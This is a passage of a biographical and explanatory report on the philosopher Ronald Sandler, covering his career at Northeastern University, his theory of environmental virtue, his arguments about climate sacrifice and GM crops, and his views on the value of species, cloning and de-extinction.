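# Ronald Sandler: career and work, from environmental virtue to AI ethics

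## Sandler's education, posts and move into technology ethics

Ronald Sandler is a professor of philosophy at Northeastern University in Boston, where he directs the Ethics Institute, a center for research and teaching in applied ethics. He became known in the 2000s for a theory of environmental virtue, an account of which character traits make someone relate well to the natural world. Since then he has written on the value of species, on whether engineered organisms deserve moral concern and, from 2019, on how organizations can handle the ethical problems of artificial intelligence (AI). His Northeastern faculty profile, *Ronald Sandler*, lists his main research areas as environmental ethics, ethics and emerging technologies, ethical theory, and Spinoza, the subject he started with.

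### From Spinoza to virtue

Sandler received his doctorate in philosophy from the University of Wisconsin–Madison in 2001. His dissertation, *Spinoza's Ethical Theory*, examines the 17th-century Dutch philosopher Baruch Spinoza as a virtue ethicist. Virtue ethics is a family of moral theories that explain how to act and live in terms of good character traits, rather than starting from rules or consequences. For example, a virtue ethicist deciding whether to visit a friend in hospital would ask what a kind and loyal person would do.

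Virtue ethicists of the time drew almost exclusively on the ancient Greeks and Romans. Sandler thought they had missed Spinoza, who defined virtue in the *Ethics* (1677) as a person's power to act from their own nature. In the abstract on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, he wrote that his dissertation aimed to add to Spinoza scholarship and to offer present-day virtue ethicists another historical source. He returned to Spinoza in a 2005 article on *ratio* and *intuitus* (reason and intuition), the two higher kinds of knowledge in Spinoza's system, but has published little on him since.

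Sandler continued to write about virtue. In *Ignorance and Virtue* (2005), he challenged the philosopher Julia Driver, who had argued that some virtues allow or even require ignorance. Driver's best-known example is modesty, which Driver takes to mean underrating oneself. Sandler replied that a virtuous person has to be sensitive to human limits and fallibility, so virtue allows for ignorance without requiring or encouraging it.

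Sandler was also already writing about the environment. In a short 2002 article, he defended the idea that environmental ethicists should care whether their arguments move anyone to act. He argued that the usual understanding of an adequate environmental ethic already includes this concern, and that the history of philosophy offers precedents for it.

### Nanotechnology and its social setting

In autumn 2023 Sandler wrote in the *Dean's Newsletter* (2023) that he had been at Northeastern for over twenty years, so he must have arrived within about two years of finishing his doctorate. *Ronald Sandler* (2017), a biography on nanomanufacturing.us that was clearly written before its given date, lists him as an associate professor and a member of two research groups there, the Environmental Justice Research Collaborative and the Nanotechnology and Society Research Group. He took up a new subject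 through his work in the second group.

Sandler had already written about technology in 2004, when he examined the objection that genetically engineering crops is arrogant, a question about virtue as much as biotechnology. But his nanotechnology papers of 2006 to 2008 deal with institutions and social justice, and they set the pattern for much of his later work.

Nanotechnology is the engineering of materials and devices at the scale of billionths of a meter. The public backlash against genetically modified organisms (GMOs) did a lot to persuade scientists, companies and regulators to look at nanotechnology's social and ethical side. Sandler and W. D. Kay, a political scientist at Northeastern, criticized the comparison between the two technologies in *The GMO-Nanotech (Dis)Analogy?* (2006). According to PhilPeople's summary, they objected that it overstates the likelihood of a similar backlash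 and gives people mistaken ideas about why anyone should consult the public or study ethical issues, and about what such work is for. If the purpose of consultation is to prevent a backlash, it has succeeded once people stop complaining, even if no one has addressed their complaints.

Sandler and Kay made a more pointed criticism the same year in *The National Nanotechnology Initiative and the Social Good*. The Initiative is the US government's program for coordinating nanotechnology research across its agencies. It aims to promote the technology in a way that benefits US citizens, which includes a commitment to responsible development. Sandler and Kay assessed its efforts to meet that commitment and concluded, according to the abstract on PhilPeople, that it lacked adequate ways for people to raise social and ethical issues, consider them and, where appropriate, address them.

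This complaint is about procedure, so good intentions don't resolve it. An agency can sincerely promise responsible development, and even fund ethics research, without assigning anyone to receive problems and act on them. Sandler returned to this gap more than a decade later, when companies began to publish AI principles.

Sandler made the general argument in *Nanotechnology and Social Context* (2007), which he wrote alone. He claims that people can fully identify the social and ethical challenges of nanotechnology only by considering the technology's characteristic features together with the society it is entering. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, doing so reveals many "social context issues," which are problems that arise because something is already wrong with that society.

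Suppose nanotechnology produces a better cancer drug in a country where many people have no health insurance. Even if the drug is safe and effective, poorer patients will still go without it, and a review of only its chemistry and side effects would miss this.

Sandler's claim is about what it takes to identify the challenges in full. If the drug widens a gap in health, whoever is planning its introduction has a reason to know about the gap, even though the drug didn't create it. Any expensive drug would have the same effect, whether or not it used nanotechnology. A skeptic can fairly ask how much of the gap the people developing the technology should be responsible for repairing.

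Sandler and Tamara Garcia applied the same approach to human enhancement in *Enhancing Justice?* (2008). Enhancement technologies are drugs, implants or genetic changes meant to raise abilities such as memory above their normal level. Garcia and Sandler accepted that these technologies may be neither just nor unjust in themselves, but judged them more likely to worsen injustice than to relieve it under existing social conditions.

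This might happen through price, for example. If a memory implant costs as much as a car, families who are already ahead will buy it first and use it to get further ahead. The conclusion is a forecast that depends on conditions a government could change, such as by offering enhancements to the worst-off first. So the argument doesn't show that enhancement is wrong in itself, or settle whether it would be better to restrict the technology or to reform the society around it.

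### Collaborators

Besides Kay and Garcia, several people recur in Sandler's work. Philip Cafaro, an environmental philosopher, edited the first anthology on environmental virtue ethics with him. Clare Palmer, who works on environmental and animal ethics, wrote a survey of environmental ethics with him and Katie McShane for the *Annual Review of Environment and Resources* in 2014. The survey covers the field's secular Western traditions, including the dispute over whether anything besides human beings has value of its own.

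Sandler's joint work with Judith Crane and John Basl is more technical and uses some terms that come up often in the rest of this report. A thing has instrumental value when it is useful as a means to something else. Bees, for example, have instrumental value for an orchard owner because they pollinate the trees. Intrinsic value is the value a thing has for its own sake, apart from its usefulness. Someone who thinks a remote forest would be worth keeping even if no one ever benefited from it believes the forest has intrinsic value. A being has moral status, or is morally considerable, if others must take its interests or its good into account for its own sake. If dogs have moral status, a person who kicks a dog wrongs the dog, even if it has no owner to upset.

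Sandler and Crane published *On the Moral Considerability of Homo sapiens and Other Species* (2006), on whether a species can have moral status beyond that of its individual members. In two later papers, from 2011 and 2017, they examined the philosopher Philippa Foot's proposal that we judge a human being good or bad in much the way we judge a plant or an animal as a good or bad member of its kind. They worked out which understanding of species such judgments need, and argued that Foot's project can succeed, but not in the way she had in mind.

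Basl has been Sandler's closest collaborator on technology. He earned his doctorate at Wisconsin–Madison in 2011, ten years after Sandler earned his there. While still a graduate student, he began spending his summers in Northeastern's nanotechnology group on a research fellowship that ran from 2008 to 2012, according to Northeastern University's *John Basl*. In 2010 the two published a commentary on transhumanism, the movement in favor of using technology to exceed human limits. In 2013 they published an edited book on engineered life and two papers on what, if anything, synthetic organisms are owed. The subject needed new work because an organism built in a laboratory is both an artifact and alive, and people tend to think that artifacts have only instrumental value while living things have some value of their own.

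Basl is now an associate professor at Northeastern and, according to his *Affiliations and Projects*, the Ethics Institute's associate director and AI and data ethics lead. Northeastern University names Sandler and Basl as the researchers on two of the Institute's projects, one on committees that oversee AI and data ethics inside organizations and one on whether an AI system could have moral status. Basl also wrote a chapter on that second question, without Sandler, for an anthology that Sandler edited.

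### Chair, director and interim dean

Sandler has held three administrative posts at Northeastern, only one of which has clear dates. He chaired the Department of Philosophy and Religion for some years. An author biography on LibraryThing, *Ronald L. Sandler*, lists him as both department chair and director of the Ethics Institute. It probably dates from between 2014 and 2018, because the newest book it mentions is *Food Ethics*. He was no longer chair by 2023, when The Huntington News, Northeastern's student newspaper, identified the philosopher Serena Parekh as chair. Northeastern Global News still called him chair on its page *Ronald Sandler* in February 2026, but that was out of date. The university's faculty profile did not list the title in July 2026.

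The Ethics Institute's founding is harder to date because Northeastern University's *Ethics Institute* page doesn't list a year. Sandler was director by January 27, 2020, when a PhilJobs notice, *Associate Director, Ethics Institute*, listed him in that role as the contact for applicants. The LibraryThing biography suggests he had held the post for at least a couple of years by then.

The Institute is part of the philosophy and religion department and works with other parts of the university, including law, computer science, engineering, biology and journalism. It covers a wide range of subjects. In April 2025, for example, it held a meeting on the governance of outer space with the Carnegie Council, an organization for ethics in international affairs, according to the Council's *Ronald Sandler* page. AI has become a large part of its work. In August 2023, Northeastern Global News reported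 in *Is facial recognition identifying you?* that, by Sandler's count, the Institute alone had a dozen researchers working on AI and data ethics.

On July 1, 2023, Sandler became interim dean of the College of Social Sciences and Humanities, which had 272 full-time faculty members. He gave up chairing the search committee for a new dean to take the post, The Huntington News reported. The next dean was Kellee Tsai, a political scientist from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. Her start date was February 26, 2024, according to Northeastern Global News' *Kellee Tsai appointed dean of the College of Social Sciences and Humanities*, and in Northeastern University's *Dean's Newsletter* (2024) Tsai confirmed arriving at the end of that month. Sandler's interim deanship therefore lasted a little under eight months.

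Sandler's current posts are the professorship and the directorship of the Institute. He still lectures on conservation as well as technology. At Stanford he spoke about whether conservationists, who for forty years have mostly tried to limit and repair human damage, should take a more creative and design-minded approach to other species. His research funders include the National Science Foundation, the National Endowment for the Humanities and the Woodrow Wilson Center, according to the Stanford Humanities Center's *Where Does Conservation Go from Here?*

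### Books

The dates below are mostly those that Northeastern University gives. Other catalogs put a few of the books a year earlier.

- *Environmental Virtue Ethics* (2005), edited with Philip Cafaro: fourteen essays, ten of them new, on the place of character in environmental thought.
- *Character and Environment* (2007): Sandler's own theory of environmental virtue.
- *Environmental Justice and Environmentalism* (2007), edited with Phaedra Pezzullo: essays on the challenge that social justice poses to the environmental movement.
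- *The Ethics of Species* (2012): an introduction to the value of species and the moral importance of the boundaries between them, with climate change, species engineering and human enhancement as test cases.
- *Designer Biology* (2013), edited with John Basl: thirteen chapters on deliberate intervention in living systems, from sex selection to geoengineering.
- *Ethics and Emerging Technologies* (2014), as editor: an anthology on how to evaluate new technologies.
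- *Food Ethics: The Basics* (2015, with a later edition in 2024): an introduction to ethical questions about producing and eating food.
- *Environmental Ethics: Theory in Practice* (2018): a textbook that works through the main theories with classic and recent cases.

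## What makes a character trait an environmental virtue

In 1983 the philosopher Thomas Hill asked what kind of person would pave over a patch of natural landscape that was in nobody's way. He suggested that such a person probably lacks traits that help people develop humility and appreciation, even if the paving harms no one. Later philosophers proposed more environmental virtues, usually borrowing them from relations between people. For example, Geoffrey Frasz argued for friendship with the land, and Jennifer Welchman argued that a good steward of nature needs loyalty and benevolence.

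Sandler (2004), in *Towards an Adequate Environmental Virtue Ethic*, calls this borrowing "extensionism" and argues that it leaves gaps. Suppose someone has just come across a stand of trees and wants to clear it for a frisbee pitch. Loyalty and friendship depend on a shared history, which this person doesn't have with the trees. Compassion applies only where something can suffer, and the person bears the trees no malice. Sandler therefore proposes a separate virtue, "ecological sensitivity," which applies to all human dealings with nature, just as compassion applies wherever others might suffer.

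### Four doubts about environmental virtue

Sandler answers four doubts that led many environmental ethicists to think an account of virtue could only supplement a theory based on rights, consequences or intrinsic value.

The first objection is that no one can specify environmental virtue objectively, because cultures disagree about it. Sandler responds with a test adapted from Aristotle. A character virtue exists wherever human beings characteristically engage in some activity, have a disposition that guides their decisions about it, could have had a different disposition, and can rationally assess which dispositions are more justified. The first three conditions hold in every culture, since everyone affects the natural environment and people vary in how they regard it. Sandler supports the fourth by pointing to existing arguments, such as Paul Taylor's case against the belief that humans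 are superior to other living things. Anyone who argues against Taylor, he says, is already assessing dispositions rationally, which shows that people can reason about the question even if they never settle it.

The second doubt is that virtue ethicists can't criticize their own culture, because they take their standards from it. Sandler's answer follows from his first one. If the content of ecological sensitivity doesn't depend on culture, and everyone ought to have it, critics can use it to judge any society's practices.

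The third doubt is whether virtues can guide action, since being told to be ecologically sensitive doesn't tell anyone which trees to cut down. Sandler draws on other virtue ethicists, such as Rosalind Hursthouse, and offers "v-rules," which are instructions derived from virtues. "Be honest" is a very general one. A more specific one, drawn from compassion, is to help relieve other people's suffering when doing so requires little sacrifice. People can learn and apply these rules before they have the virtue. When the rules conflict or don't cover a case, they can turn to role models and to advisers with more moral experience. Sandler imagines a woman who is thinking of clearing old-growth forest to improve the view from her den. She should look into the ecological effects, apply the v-rules she knows and, if she is still unsure, ask someone wiser. He accepts that two virtuous people might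 still disagree.

The last doubt is that virtue ethicists can't set firm limits on what people do to nature. Sandler replies that acting in an ecologically insensitive way is vicious, and therefore impermissible, unless another virtue justifies it. If having more than two children is ecologically insensitive in some setting, for example, it is impermissible there. But when a real threat to human health requires a large release of toxic chemicals, Sandler would decide case by case. The limits are therefore firm only after someone has weighed the virtues against each other, and he offers no formula for that.

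Sandler argued that ecological sensitivity is a virtue but, as he acknowledged, did not say in any detail what it consists of.

### The ends that virtues serve

In *A Theory of Environmental Virtue*, Sandler (2006) judges whether any character trait is a virtue by how well it promotes certain ends. Some of these ends, such as a person's own health or friendships, are relative to the agent. Others, such as the good of a wild animal, are independent of the agent and give anyone a reason to act.

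Sandler developed the theory in *Character and Environment* (2007). According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he begins with what any social animal needs to flourish, including survival, relative freedom from pain, the enjoyments typical of its species and the continuation of its group. Humans also need autonomy, knowledge and meaning in their lives. Some ends are unrelated to human flourishing, such as preserving a remote species that is of no use to people. Circumstances affect which traits promote these ends, so a virtue in one society may not be a virtue in another.

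A virtue can be environmental in three ways, and a single trait may qualify in more than one:

- **Environmentally justified:** environmental considerations are part of what makes the trait a virtue. Temperance is an example, because heavy consumption damages ecosystems.
- **Environmentally responsive:** the trait is directed at natural things. Someone who feels wonder at a forest is responding to the forest itself.
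- **Environmentally productive:** the trait helps people secure environmental goods. A campaigner who spends years trying to save a wetland needs perseverance, even though perseverance isn't about nature.

Sandler sorts environmental virtues into virtues of sustainability, communion with nature, respect for nature, environmental activism and stewardship. This range is much broader than the single virtue he discussed in 2004.

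In *Nature, Virtue, and the Nature of Virtue*, Meyers (2010) objects that none of this requires a distinct environmental virtue, and would instead widen the traditional virtues to cover the nonhuman world. The best reply is Sandler's frisbee pitch example, which he uses to argue that the traditional virtues are not enough. But he tests only a few of them, and Meyers could say that clearing trees for so little shows a lack of humility or temperance. Their positions are also closer than they look, because Sandler's 2006 theory already counts many traditional virtues as environmental. They still disagree about whether ecological sensitivity adds anything once people have extended the traditional virtues as far as they can.

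The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews questions Sandler's denial that human beings have a privileged place in nature. The reviewer imagines a runaway train heading for a child and would not hesitate to divert it toward several cows. On this view, people can value animals for their own sake and still rank humans above them.

Sandler's best reply draws on his argument, elsewhere in the same book, that people can't show wild animals all the compassion they show each other because doing so would be incompatible with human flourishing. He could say that saving the child expresses the compassion appropriate to a human life, without implying that humans rank higher in nature. The reviewer thinks any such allowance already favors humans over other species. Both views support saving the child, but they differ on the reason.

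### Why one person should make a sacrifice

Sandler's most ambitious argument for focusing on character concerns problems that no individual can solve. Sandler (2009), in *Ethical Theory and the Problem of Inconsequentialism*, sets it out in five steps:

1. Many serious environmental problems arise over time from the unintended effects of vast numbers of tiny acts by people who don't know each other. Climate change is the leading example.
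2. An adequate environmental ethic will justify acting to address such problems.
3. It will therefore explain why a person should accept a cost to make a contribution that changes almost nothing.
4. Virtue-oriented theories support several good explanations, while standard utilitarian and Kantian theories do not.
5. Other things being equal, environmental ethicists should therefore prefer a virtue-oriented theory.

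A virtue-oriented theory, in Sandler's sense, has two levels. It counts a trait as a virtue if having that trait generally promotes the good, and it counts an action as right to the extent that the action is virtuous.

A common response to the problem is that people should campaign for better laws instead of worrying about their own emissions. Sandler replies that most people's campaigning is nearly inconsequential too, and that the advice leaves open what people should do about their emissions in the meantime.

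The fourth step depends on showing that the rival theories do worse. Act utilitarians judge each action by its consequences. If driving to work saves someone an hour and adds almost nothing to global warming, it seems they must approve of the drive. They could answer that cutting back sets an example, but one person's example rarely changes much, especially when no one else is trying.

Kantians have a different difficulty. They ask whether everyone could act on a person's principle, and whether the person treats anyone merely as a means. A parent who buys an inefficient car to take the children to soccer practice isn't using the victims of climate change as a means, since the car would serve just as well if it emitted no carbon dioxide. Kantians can appeal to a duty to help others, but a person could fulfill that duty by volunteering at a soup kitchen instead.

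Sandler also considers global utilitarians, who judge character traits and actions separately, each by its consequences. They can call materialism a vice and still approve of a materialist's shopping, because the materialist would be miserable without it. On a virtue-oriented theory, whether an action is right depends on the character the person ought to have. If indifference to other people's welfare is a vice, an indifferent act is at least presumptively wrong, regardless of what other people do. Consuming less is also a smaller sacrifice for someone who isn't materialistic.

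One person's temperance affects the climate about as little as one person's decision not to drive, so temperance passes Sandler's test only if he asks what happens when people in general have it. He says that patterns among people matter to the theory, but he doesn't specify exactly how to make the comparison. Some utilitarians can also consider what happens when people in general have a trait. Galvagni (2023) points out in *Climate Change and Virtue Ethics* that a consequentialist who judges actions by the virtues gets the same benefit. Sandler agrees, and says his argument favors virtue-oriented theories in general, including utilitarian ones.

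Dale Jamieson, another environmental philosopher, had started from similar premises but argued that utilitarians should act as virtue theorists about climate change because that would produce the best results. Sandler objects that this leaves them with two conflicting judgments and no principled way to decide which comes first. The drive has the best consequences when judged alone, but not when judged as part of a general approach to climate change.

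### How much harm one person does

All of this assumes that an individual's contribution is nearly inconsequential. In 2011 the philosopher John Nolt challenged that assumption, estimating that an average American's lifetime greenhouse gas emissions cause the severe suffering or death of one or two people.

Kawall (2011) explains in *Future Harms and Current Offspring* that by 2040, an average American born in 1960 will have contributed about one two-billionth of the greenhouse gases behind climate change. If climate change kills or severely harms two billion people over the next thousand years, that American's share is one person.

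Sandler replied in the same journal issue with *Beware of Averages*. According to PhilPeople, he credited Nolt with a correct point about individual contributions to greenhouse gas levels, but his title is a warning against relying on averages. An average can mislead here because dividing up a total doesn't show what any one person's actions change. Kawall makes this kind of objection with a thought experiment in which an evil genius makes someone choose between giving one person a lethal dose of poison and dividing the dose among two billion people. The total is the same, but the first option kills someone and the second probably harms no one.

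The best answer to Kawall is that one person's emissions add to those other people are already putting into the atmosphere. Avram Hiller argues in *A “Famine, Affluence, and Morality” for Climate Change?* that the expected increase in harm is what matters. No one knows exactly at what point more warming would cause greater damage, so each addition carries some risk. Using Nolt's estimate, Hiller calculates that a 25-mile Sunday drive causes about six person-hours of expected harm, roughly equivalent to ruining someone's afternoon.

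Later estimates are mostly lower than Nolt's, though they measure different things. Broome (2021), in *How much harm does each of us do?*, tentatively estimates that an average American's emissions shorten other people's lives by six or seven years in total if the world does little about climate change, and by about half a year if it responds moderately strongly. A study in *Nature Communications*, described in IFLScience's *The Carbon Emissions of Three Americans Are Enough to Kill One Person*, estimated that an average American's emissions would cause 0.29 deaths over the next century.

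These numbers weaken Sandler's fourth step. Even on Broome's lower figure, a person's emissions can make almost no difference to climate change as a whole and still shorten someone's life by months, so act utilitarians have a reason to skip a pointless drive. Sandler's argument is stronger for large sacrifices. Kawall notes that Americans who tried to live with almost no emissions might lose their jobs and healthcare, and suffer as much as the people they were trying to protect. An act utilitarian would tell them to stop well before that point, but a virtue-oriented theorist could still expect them to do their fair share, even if it harmed them more than it helped others.

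### Genetically modified crops

Sandler has also applied his theory to genetically modified crops. In 2004, according to PhilPeople, he discussed the objection that people who engineer crops show arrogance, hubris and disaffection. These are complaints about character, so evidence that the crops are safe to eat doesn't answer them.

He returned to the subject in *Character and Environment*. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he judges GM crops by a v-rule he calls the external goods criterion, under which people should support a technology only if they have reason to believe that it won't disrupt the ecosystems they depend on. He thinks most GM crops fail this test because they are tied to a kind of industrial farming that harms soils, depletes water and deprives people in poor countries of their livelihoods. He makes an exception for golden rice, which is engineered to supply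 vitamin A and could prevent many children from going blind. A nonprofit organization developed it for free distribution to poor farmers, who could crossbreed it with local varieties.

Sandler rejects the view that using GM crops is inherently hubristic, in the sense of claiming too much power over nature. He thinks farmers could use them in ways that respect ecological limits, for example as part of a diverse set of crops or an integrated approach to managing pests.

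The reviewer disagrees most strongly here. He or she thinks all GM crops reflect a mistaken belief that people are wise enough to control nature down to the genome, and that even golden rice supports industrial farming by letting people get more of their nutrition from a single cash crop. Citing the activist Vandana Shiva, the reviewer describes golden rice in India as a substitute for bathua, a wild plant containing vitamin A that was freely available before industrial farming spread.

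The complaint about industrial farming fits within Sandler's theory. If golden rice does entrench harmful farming, it fails the external goods criterion, and critics can object on that basis without appealing to hubris. The complaint about the genome is harder to defend, because farmers have long changed plants through breeding, and few people consider that disrespectful to nature. Working directly on genes gives people finer control, but that alone doesn't show they have overestimated what they know.

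### Deferring to ecological processes

Humility plays a larger part in Sandler's 2026 article in *The Monist*, "The case for deference in Ecosystem Management." According to the abstract in Northeastern University's *Technology, Animals, and the Environment*, Sandler argues for deferring to ecological and evolutionary processes, appealing to environmental values, impartiality among species and organisms, and humility. Some theorists instead want to engineer ecosystems to improve the welfare of wild animals, secure justice for them or provide more resources for people.

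The appeal to impartiality presumably works because anyone who redesigns an ecosystem has to favor some of its inhabitants over others. Humility matters because people understand ecosystems poorly and can't easily undo their mistakes.

Sandler also argues that climate change strengthens the case for deference, although he had argued in a 2013 article that rapid ecological change undermines the traditional reasons for nature reserves and restoration. The two positions are compatible if deference means letting ecosystems change rather than holding them to a past state.

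In *The emerging movement against wild animal suffering*, Sandler and Palmer (2025) describe the movement's case for intervention without endorsing it. Most people would help an injured hiker, even a stranger. Sandler and Palmer ask readers to imagine instead a tortoise stuck on its back that will suffer and die unless someone turns it over, which takes almost no effort. On this view, if suffering matters whatever the species, it is hard to see why people should help only other humans, or why it should matter whether a person or a parasite caused the suffering.

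The scale of the problem strengthens the argument. Many species produce huge numbers of offspring, most of which die young, so ordinary ecological processes may involve far more suffering than humans cause directly. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes the long-term goal as "the gradual supplanting of the natural by the just." She argues that human power now reaches everywhere, so leaving wild animals alone is also a choice about how they live. Advocates accept that no one can responsibly redesign an ecosystem today. They favor research and modest steps such as vaccination and fertility control, and see genetic changes to predators as a later possibility.

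They can also answer each of Sandler's reasons. Few people would let a human famine continue out of respect for a natural process, so environmental values would have to be very important to justify tolerating the same suffering in animals. A plant or a species can't suffer, so treating all organisms impartially may mean overlooking the most important difference between them. And humility is a reason to test interventions slowly on a small scale, as many advocates propose.

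Sandler and Palmer report strong objections to the larger ambition. Animals in an ecosystem depend on one another so closely that helping some will often hurt others, and a system without predation or competition would resemble a large zoo. Another uncomfortable implication is that if most wild lives are bad and no one can improve them, the huge loss of wild vertebrates over the past 50 years starts to look like a good thing.

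These objections have less force against a limited intervention, such as eliminating the New World screwworm, a fly whose larvae eat the flesh of living animals. Advocates would need good evidence that removing the fly wouldn't cause more suffering elsewhere. Sandler claims only a substantial presumption in favor of deference, which such evidence could in principle overcome.

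## Whether species, engineered organisms and machines matter morally

Eliminating the screwworm would spare many animals, but it would end a species. Whether the extinction would be a loss beyond the deaths of the flies depends on what a species is worth. Sandler thinks people should value species for their own sake, but he doubts that a species has interests of its own.

### Why a species lacks interests

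In *On the Moral Considerability of Homo sapiens and Other Species* (2006), Sandler and Crane respond to the philosopher Lawrence Johnson, who wanted to explain why people should care about future generations. This is hard to explain because what people do now affects who will be born. If a country decides to burn more coal, couples may meet at different times and have different children. The people who later live with the damage can't say the decision made them worse off, since without it they would never have existed.

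Johnson's solution starts from the species *Homo sapiens*, which already exists. Future people will be parts of it. If the species has interests, and a virtuous person would care about them, then people today have a reason to care about its future parts.

Sandler and Crane accept that a species is a single, scattered thing with organisms as its parts. But a Styrofoam cup is also a single thing with parts, and it has no interests. Johnson therefore has to show that species are alive. He defines a living thing as a process that uses feedback to keep itself within a favorable range of states. An organism fits this definition because its genes limit the states it can be in. A species doesn't, since it can evolve in indefinitely many directions. Johnson could loosen the definition until species count as living, but that would weaken the reason for thinking that every living thing has interests.

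It is also hard to say what a species' interests would be. They can't always include keeping its present traits, because it may have to lose some of them to survive. Sandler and Crane think the best candidates are a large population, a long existence and the ability to adapt. Even then, Johnson would have to show that people ought to care about these interests. Even if an oak tree has an interest in sunlight, its owner may not have a duty to provide it.

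These interests wouldn't protect future people either, because a species might last longest with billions of members living badly. Sandler and Crane think concern for the human species doesn't require concern for each future human, just as concern for a person doesn't require concern for each cell her body will produce.

The argument would also apply to every other species, so each future bacterium would matter as much as each future human. Johnson could reply that humans matter more because of what they can think and feel, but then those abilities, rather than belonging to a species, would account for most of their moral importance.

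### What a species is worth

Sandler still thinks that losing a species is worse than losing the same number of common animals. In a podcast interview with UVA Law (2022), he imagined a project that would kill either 1,000 pigeons or the last 1,000 members of a rare species with the same capacities, which he called "smigeons." The birds would suffer equally, so suffering can't explain why killing the smigeons seems worse. Sandler thinks it is worse because a distinctive form of life would disappear, along with the natural history it carries and whatever might have evolved from it.

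In *The Ethics of Species*, Sandler distinguishes several kinds of value a species might have. Besides instrumental value, it might have subjective value, which people give something by caring about it for its own sake, as they do with an heirloom. It might also have objective value, which wouldn't depend on anyone's caring. He considers two kinds of objective value. Natural historical value comes from a thing's evolutionary past, and inherent worth belongs to a thing with a good of its own that others ought to consider.

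Sandler told UVA Law that he doesn't know how anyone could adequately justify the claim that species have objective value. He thinks their value is subjective, but not a matter of taste. He says people ought to value species for what they are, because that is a fitting response to understanding them. He compares this to art, where someone who learns when a painting was made and what was new about it has better reasons for valuing it than someone who just likes the colors.

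The last human alive might painlessly sterilize every remaining wolf. On Sandler's account, the wolves' disappearance after that person's death would take no value out of the world, because no one would be left to value them. He can still say that sterilizing them would be wrong, because a person ought to appreciate wolves. But anyone who thinks the world would also be worse without them has to accept some form of objective value.

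Sandler thinks the case for conservation rarely depends on this dispute, because species also matter to cultures, support fisheries and protect coasts from storms, and destroying them may be unjust to future people. The kind of value species have matters more when conservationists have to choose what to do. In *The Ethics of Species*, for example, Sandler argues against assisted colonization, which moves a threatened species outside its historical range. As the podcast's host, Mike Livermore, summarized the reasoning, the move loses much of the species' value, and how much it preserves is unclear.

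Saving a species can also require killing other animals. The US Fish and Wildlife Service has a plan to kill up to 470,000 barred owls over thirty years to protect the northern spotted owl. The philosopher Jay Odenbaugh defended the plan, arguing that protecting the spotted owl also protects old-growth forests, which store carbon. According to Northeastern University, Sandler and four co-authors replied in 2025 that the link to climate change is too uncertain to show that the benefits outweigh the harm to the barred owls. They think this makes other considerations more important, and that some of these count against the plan.

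### Crossing species boundaries

Sandler concludes in *The Ethics of Species* that the boundaries between species have subjective but not objective ethical significance. If scientists put a spider's gene into a goat, the experiment isn't wrong because it crosses a species boundary. They still have to consider the goat's welfare and any risk to other animals, as they would with any experiment. Sandler examines arguments against mixing species, including that it is repugnant, that it is unnatural and that it violates an organism's integrity.

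He likewise concludes that belonging to *Homo sapiens* doesn't affect a being's inherent worth or moral status. Moral status depends partly on capacities, such as the ability to suffer, and partly on relationships and the kind of life humans lead. Sandler's dog and a wild wolf have similar capacities, and he shouldn't cause either unnecessary suffering. But he also has a duty to look after the dog, because he took on that responsibility when he got her.

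A common objection to capacity-based views is that some people with severe cognitive disabilities have fewer capacities than some animals. Sandler can reply that people's relationships with one another give them duties they don't have to a wolf. This reply works well for someone with a family and a community, but it is less convincing for a person whom everyone has abandoned, who surely has the same moral status.

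### Cloning the black-footed ferret

If crossing species boundaries isn't wrong in itself, conservationists have to judge each use of biotechnology on its merits. In 2021, Sandler, Moses and Wisely did this for cloning the black-footed ferret, an endangered North American animal that captive breeding had saved from extinction. According to Northeastern University, they assessed the cloning by its goals, means and desirability.

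The goal is genetic rescue. A small population can accumulate harmful genes, and adding animals with different genes can make it healthier. This is a good reason to intervene if the population lacks diversity and the new genes are likely to help.

When no living animal can supply those genes, scientists can clone a ferret from the frozen cells of a dead one. To judge this method, they have to ask whether they can use it responsibly, which includes considering the welfare of the animals involved.

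The last test is whether the project is desirable overall. A cloning program could have a good goal and treat its animals well, but still be a poor choice if protecting more habitat would help the ferrets more.

Sandler and his co-authors call their analysis preliminary. They recommend ways to introduce cloning into the ferret's recovery responsibly. Palmer and Sandler used similar questions in a 2025 paper on assisted reproduction in conservation, and concluded that such projects need to be evaluated case by case.

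### Why de-extinction changes less than it seems to

Sandler defended a similar position on engineering species in a 2019 article, *Should We Engineer Species in Order to Save Them?* According to PhilPeople, he argued that neither de-extinction nor gene drives (genetic changes designed to spread through a wild population) are wrong in principle, and that either might sometimes be better than the alternatives. But he argued that de-extinction is less transformative for conservation than it first appears.

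Engineered animals still need somewhere to live. Sandler told Inside Climate News, in *A Biotech Firm Says Its Genetic Tweaks of a Wolf Amount to 'De-Extinction'*, that the aim is to have organisms in suitable ecosystems, which means protecting or restoring habitat. The technology also does not remove the causes of extinction, including climate change and overuse.

In 2017, Sandler had also pointed out that bringing back a long-extinct animal such as the mammoth doesn't fit neatly into either of the usual justifications for new conservation technologies, which are that they make existing work more efficient or that nothing else will work. Cloning a ferret helps a species that conservationists are already trying to save, but there are no mammoths left to save.

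In April 2025, Colossal Biosciences announced it had brought back the dire wolf, which disappeared more than 10,000 years ago. Its scientists had edited gray wolf DNA to include dire wolf traits. In *Did scientists genetically engineer the long-extinct dire wolf* (Northeastern Global News), Sandler called the result "a genetically modified gray wolf" with some amazing features. He thought it mattered less whether the pups were dire wolves than whether the technology could help living species, such as the endangered red wolf.

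His account of value supports that priority. People should value a species partly for its long, unplanned history, which scientists can't recreate by copying some of its traits.

Sandler also worried that de-extinction could become a "moral distraction" from climate change and habitat loss, according to Northeastern Global News. Whether it does depends on where the money and attention would otherwise go. If Colossal's investors would never have funded habitat protection, their spending diverts no money from it. The worry is more serious if politicians start to think extinction is reversible and cut protections for living animals.

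Sandler suggested a broader way to evaluate such projects in Northeastern's 2024 Klein Lecture, described in Northeastern Global News' *Is it ethical to bioengineer plants and animals* (2024). People should ask about a technology's risks and uses, and about the environmental values at stake, such as a tree's place in traditional Hawaiian life. They should also ask how the technology might change conservation itself, much as cars changed how people live as well as making travel more efficient. Sandler ended by asking to what extent his audience wanted to live in a biological world that humans had designed.

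### Organisms that are also artifacts

Some organisms are already largely the product of human design. Scientists have built a bacterium's chromosome and used it to control a living cell. Others have engineered microbes to make an ingredient for a malaria drug.

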